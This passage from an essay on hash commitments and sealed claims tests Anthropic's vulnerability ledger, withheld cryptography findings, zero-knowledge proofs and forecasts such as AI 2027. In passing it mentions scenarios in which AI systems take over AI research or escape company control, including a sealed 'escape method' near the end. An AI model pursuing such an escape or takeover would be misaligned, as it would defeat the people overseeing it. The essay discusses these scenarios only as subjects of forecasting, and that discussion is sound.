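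An entry at first contains only a hash and a date. Once the maintainers have the report, Anthropic adds the status, severity ratings and date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the waiting period ends.

One finding concerns c-blosc2, a library that other programs use to compress data. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) gives its history:

1. On 27 March 2026 the maintainer received a report from Trail of Bits, one of the six firms, and released a fix the same day.
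2. On 29 March Anthropic logged the finding in its tracking system.
3. Anthropic dates the hash to 9 April, at 11:49 Pacific time.
4. On 9 May the maintainer acknowledged the report.
5. On 17 August Anthropic published the report and the file behind the hash.

The file has 15 labelled fields. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies that they come in alphabetical order with no spaces between them, so anyone who rebuilds the file gets the same bytes and can check its hash against the ledger.

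Six of the 15 fields are empty, including those for when the model found the flaw, where it is in the code and how to trigger it. The rest amounts to essentially one sentence, which describes how part of the program fails to check some data and so can write past the end of its allotted memory. Trail of Bits confirmed that the flaw was real.

### Testing the ledger

The same five doubts apply to Anthropic as to Moreau, starting with the date. Anthropic warns that the "Date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. A sceptic can therefore rely only on the day someone outside Anthropic first saw the hash.

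Even a correct date may prove little. The table adds two findings, from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-ZQ8AY22X · craftcms/cms* (2026) and *ANT-2026-3CJT2BP4 · libjxl* (2026). Craft CMS is a program for running websites, and libjxl handles images.

| Software | Report sent | Fix released | Date given for the hash | Text published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-blosc2 | 27 March | 27 March | 9 April | 17 August |
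| Craft CMS | 18 February | 18 February | 8 May | 20 May |
| libjxl | 9 April | 30 June | 9 April | 17 August |

For c-blosc2 and Craft CMS, the hash is later than the public fix, so anyone could have described the flaw after reading the fix. The libjxl hash is much better evidence because it would show that Anthropic knew about the flaw 82 days before the fix appeared. The ledger seems to have gone public around 22 May, so an outsider who saved a copy then could confirm about half of those 82 days.

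For any flaw reported to maintainers, their own dated record of the report is better evidence than the hash. No one outside Anthropic can provide similar evidence for findings that it has hashed but not yet reported.

Anthropic could easily get outside evidence for all its dates by making one OpenTimestamps proof of the ledger file after each update, which would date every hash in the file. It already publishes a checksum with every update, a single hash of the data behind the dashboard, and the November update was revision 40. But the checksum is on the same website as the data, so anybody who could alter one could alter the other. Neither the dashboard nor its explanatory page mentions an outside timestamp, witness or mirror, though somebody may have stamped a copy without announcing it.

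Anthropic used to make a stronger claim about the dates. On 22 May, Anthropic (2026) said the hashes let it prove a finding's existence and "commitment date" without revealing the contents. By November it claimed only that readers could check later details against the hashes, and it had added the warning about its own records. The new wording is more accurate. Anthropic's list of changes to the site omits it, though the list includes changes as small as a switch of time zone. The earliest entry is from August, so Anthropic may have changed the wording before it started the list. An unrelated site that copies pages shared on Hacker News still has the May text.

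Anthropic guards better against silent editing. It promises never to remove a hash. If it edits a finding, it marks the old hash as withdrawn and adds a new entry for the new text. If an outside firm changes a severity rating, the published page shows both the sealed rating and the new one. Readers have to trust Anthropic to keep these promises, because it offers nothing like the consistency proofs of certificate logs. But anyone who regularly saves the ledger file could catch a missing hash, just as Ljungqvist and colleagues caught missing stock recommendations.

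If Anthropic withdraws an entry without ever revealing its sealed text, readers see only the hash and date. They can't tell whether the finding was false, somebody else had already reported it, or Anthropic had just reworded it.

The sealed file contains no salt, but two other fields partly serve as one by accident. The identifier ends in eight characters that look like random picks from a set of 32, which would allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the file records its creation time to the second. But the c-blosc2 and Craft CMS files were created 55 seconds apart, which suggests that Anthropic imported many findings at once and that the creation times of other entries may be easier to guess. An attacker who had guessed another entry's wording and the hour of its creation would have to try about 4 quadrillion combinations. At a billion a second, this would take one machine about six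 and a half weeks, or a hundred machines about 11 hours. Guessing the exact wording is much harder, so the hashes probably hide their contents well enough, but a proper salt would remove the doubt without any drawback.

The file doesn't name its author either, except through the "ANT" at the start of the identifier. That is probably enough to stop somebody else from claiming the hash, but it can't show that Anthropic found the flaw first. Garrity points out in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that another company, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw.

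### How many findings failed?

The public total makes selective disclosure harder. If Anthropic opened a hundred impressive findings and left the other 7,249 sealed for years, anyone could see that. The total can also fall publicly, as it did in November, when Anthropic reduced its count of reported findings because many duplicated its own earlier ones and explained why in its list of changes.

The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so most of the 37,966 candidates never got a hash. The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones, so the rate for the rest could be quite different.

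Anthropic also publishes how its models' severity ratings compare with those of the firms. The ratings match exactly in 88% of 1,868 cases, but the firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of the models' 302 critical ratings. The models' ratings alone would therefore have greatly overstated the number of critical flaws.

Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, checked the ledger about three weeks after its launch. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline, and Anthropic had published none of them. Another 168 would reach the deadline within a month. The ledger also omitted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had publicised in April, though Anthropic has since added it. Garrity also found that Anthropic's policy was inconsistent about when it would publish. In one passage it aimed to publish after 90 days or when a fix came out,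 whichever was sooner, and in another it would generally wait 45 days after a fix.

An unclear deadline weakens a commitment because a late reveal is often the only sign that something has gone wrong. Anthropic's first attempt had the same weakness. On 7 April Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, announced that Anthropic's new model had found thousands of serious flaws, and published the hashes of 15 documents about some of them. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever was responsible for the software. In July all 15 were still sealed, but readers could not tell whether Anthropic had broken its promise because they did not know when it had reported each flaw. A calendar deadline beside each hash would have solved this.

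Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files behind the hashes "could be empty". Even if the files were not empty, 15 hashes could support only 15 claims. The evidence for thousands of flaws was a sample of 198 reports, in which human reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time.

They also said they were relying on the difficulty of finding a text that matches a given hash, but readers need it to be hard to find two different texts with the same hash too. That was also impractical, since it would take about 2¹¹² attempts with the 224-bit version of SHA-3 that Anthropic used.

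### A secret without a hash

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption methods already in use. Secrecy about an ordinary software flaw can end when the maintainers fix the code, but no code fix can remove these weaknesses. The companies plan to replace the affected methods in their own systems by the middle of 2027, but other organisations may take much longer. The companies did not name the methods or publish a hash of the techniques and discovery dates they were withholding.

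*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an outside witness, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. US officials had briefed the centre, and Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid. His statement is much better evidence that the weaknesses are real than a hash would be, because a hash doesn't show whether a proof is correct.

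By publishing a salted hash, each company could have later proved what it had found by a certain day. If the companies publish a devastating attack on a widely used method in 2028, nobody outside will know whether they already had it in December 2026 or had something much weaker and improved it later. The answer would affect whether they were right to tell the public that there was no immediate threat. Hashes could also have supported their statement that they made the discoveries separately, if each company had sealed its result before learning of the other's.

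A hash would have done little to support a company's claim that it told the government promptly, because a company that timestamped its result on 1 October might have had it since June. The company would also need evidence that the discovery was recent, such as records of the test run that an auditor could compare with the government's record of the report.

If the companies had published a hash on the day of discovery, rivals and foreign governments could have inferred that there was something worth looking for, even without being able to read it. They would also have learned the date, which the companies wanted to hide. The companies could have avoided both problems by timestamping the hash privately with OpenTimestamps, which mixes each hash with those of other users, so nobody could have picked theirs out. They may have done this without saying so. It would be safer than a signed token,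 since the government's advice to change encryption methods suggests that the weak ones may include those used for digital signatures.

Publishing a hash would not have calmed the public. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, describes unfounded rumours that encryption had been "cracked", and thinks many came from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were holding back discoveries. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, blames the panic on the lack of solid information and argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. People deciding whether to replace their encryption need to know which methods are weak, and a sealed claim doesn't reveal that.

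### Proving a secret without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof, which researchers have tried on AI test scores, can immediately show that a secret result is correct. In March 2026 Google's quantum computing team estimated that a future quantum computer would need far fewer resources than expected to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and other digital currencies. The team did not publish the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the attack. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the team instead published a zero-knowledge proof so that outsiders could verify the estimates without learning how to carry out the attack.

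About two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the firm had exploited bugs in Google's proof software, which accepted a false claim, and had not found a better attack. Google fixed the software, and its scientific results were unaffected. Still, anyone relying on such a proof has to trust the program that checks the claim as well as the mathematics. A hash is much simpler, so it leaves less room for this kind of mistake.

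Other researchers reproduced and improved Google's secret circuits within two months, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). They might have done so anyway, but Google had revealed how efficient an attack could be, which helps researchers decide what to work on. Anthropic and OpenAI revealed much less by not naming the methods or the size of the improvement, but this also left outsiders with almost nothing to check.

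### Sealed answers to an exam

First Proof, an experiment from February 2026, needed secrecy for only about a week. A group of mathematicians published ten research questions from their own work, along with encrypted copies of their unpublished solutions to all ten. They released the key after AI companies and others had tried the questions.

The encryption kept AI systems from finding the answers online. The early posting also made it hard for the mathematicians to adjust their solutions after seeing what the AI systems had produced. Encrypting a text does not always commit its author to it. With some common ciphers, someone can prepare one encrypted file that decrypts to different texts with different keys. AES-GCM, which George uses on the website for sealed forecasts, has this weakness, but the site also publishes a salted hash of each claim, which prevents this kind of cheating. The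 mathematicians had little reason to cheat, because other experts could check their proofs once the key was public.

Sealing the answers was not enough to establish how well the AI systems had done. OpenAI at first thought that six of its model's ten attempts were probably correct, then removed one from that list after experts had commented. The sealed answers also could not show how much human help a system had received or how many attempts it had made. A company that did badly could have chosen not to disclose that it had tried. To prevent that, the organisers would have needed a list of entrants before they released the key.

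### Forecasts in the open

The 2011 LessWrong poster published an unsalted SHA-1 hash with no hint of the subject. Even if the poster had later revealed the prediction, readers could not have known beforehand which events would count for or against it. George's website improves on this by asking for a public "premise" that describes the topic, so readers know what a prediction is about, though not what the forecaster expects to happen.

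After the reveal, three AI models judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and users vote on it. George hopes to turn the votes into a score for each forecaster. Users may favor a bold or well-written claim as much as an accurate one, and a judge who sees a vague claim only after the event still has to decide what it meant. Users also have to trust George for the dates, because George decided against using a blockchain. An outside timestamp on the list of hashes would fix that without changing how the site works.

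Open forecasts can be scored much more rigorously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. About half were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and most of the others were experts on particular risks. In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose answers were known by then. One was about when an AI system would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

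Everyone can see how badly the participants did on this question because the institute recorded all the forecasts from the start. If the participants had kept their forecasts in sealed envelopes instead, few would have revealed a forecast of 2.3%. The institute also wrote the questions so that events could settle them. But a few years of results are weak evidence about the tournament's main subject, the chance of a catastrophe later this century. The institute found little connection between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about AI.

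### An argument about what a forecast meant

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors. It describes, often month by month, how AI systems could take over AI research and become far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. The text is public and its publication date is undisputed. In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025. They judged that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the other predictions were roughly on track.

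The forecasters graded their own predictions and had to choose which quantities to count, so readers have some reason to be sceptical. But the text is public, so a critic can grade it again using different measures. Nobody could do that with a sealed forecast until its author opened it.

The larger dispute was about whether AI 2027 had predicted 2027 at all. When Kokotajlo gave a later date in late 2025, many people took this as an admission that the forecast had failed. The authors replied that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that they had always thought it would more likely than not take longer. They had mentioned this in a note to the original text, and added a dated clarification in November 2025.

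Both statements can be true. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the remaining 50% spread over later years and never. The most likely single year is 2027, but there is an 82% chance that the event doesn't happen that year, and it is more likely than not to come later or never. Someone who reads only a story set in 2027 could easily think the forecaster is confident about that year.

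A hash or a timestamp would have made no difference to this argument, because both sides were quoting the same text. A sentence near the title giving the probability of each year would have helped. It would also have made the forecast easier to grade, since a forecaster who gives 2027 an 18% chance deserves a much smaller penalty if nothing happens that year than one who gives it 90%.

### When to seal a claim

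Secrecy is easiest to justify when the text would help somebody do harm, as with an unfixed software flaw, or when publishing it would spoil a test, as with the solutions to First Proof. In both cases, the secrecy also has a natural end. It is harder to justify when it has no clear end, and a company asking for that kind of trust should let independent experts examine the claim, as the US government let Britain's cyber security agency do.

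Another reason George gives is that publishing a forecast can change what happens. If an investor announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. But a forecast about AI risk is often a warning, and its author should be pleased if people act on it and prevent the harm. Sealing it would protect her record but keep the warning from people who could act on it.

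Embarrassment is probably a common reason to seal a forecast, but it is a weaker one, because someone who fears looking foolish is likely to open the forecast only if it comes true. An unusual forecast about AI may somewhat lower its author's standing among colleagues, and she could reasonably seal it if she would otherwise write nothing down. She should then set a date for opening it whatever happens.

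Moreau could post her forecast openly in March 2026 and seal only her description of the escape method. Her wording deserves more of her time than the hash. If she writes that an AI system "will escape", her critics will ask in 2028 whether a stolen copy counts, or one that ran for a month on a forgotten server inside the company. If she publishes the forecast in 2026, somebody can ask those questions then, and she can answer them before she knows which answers would make her right.
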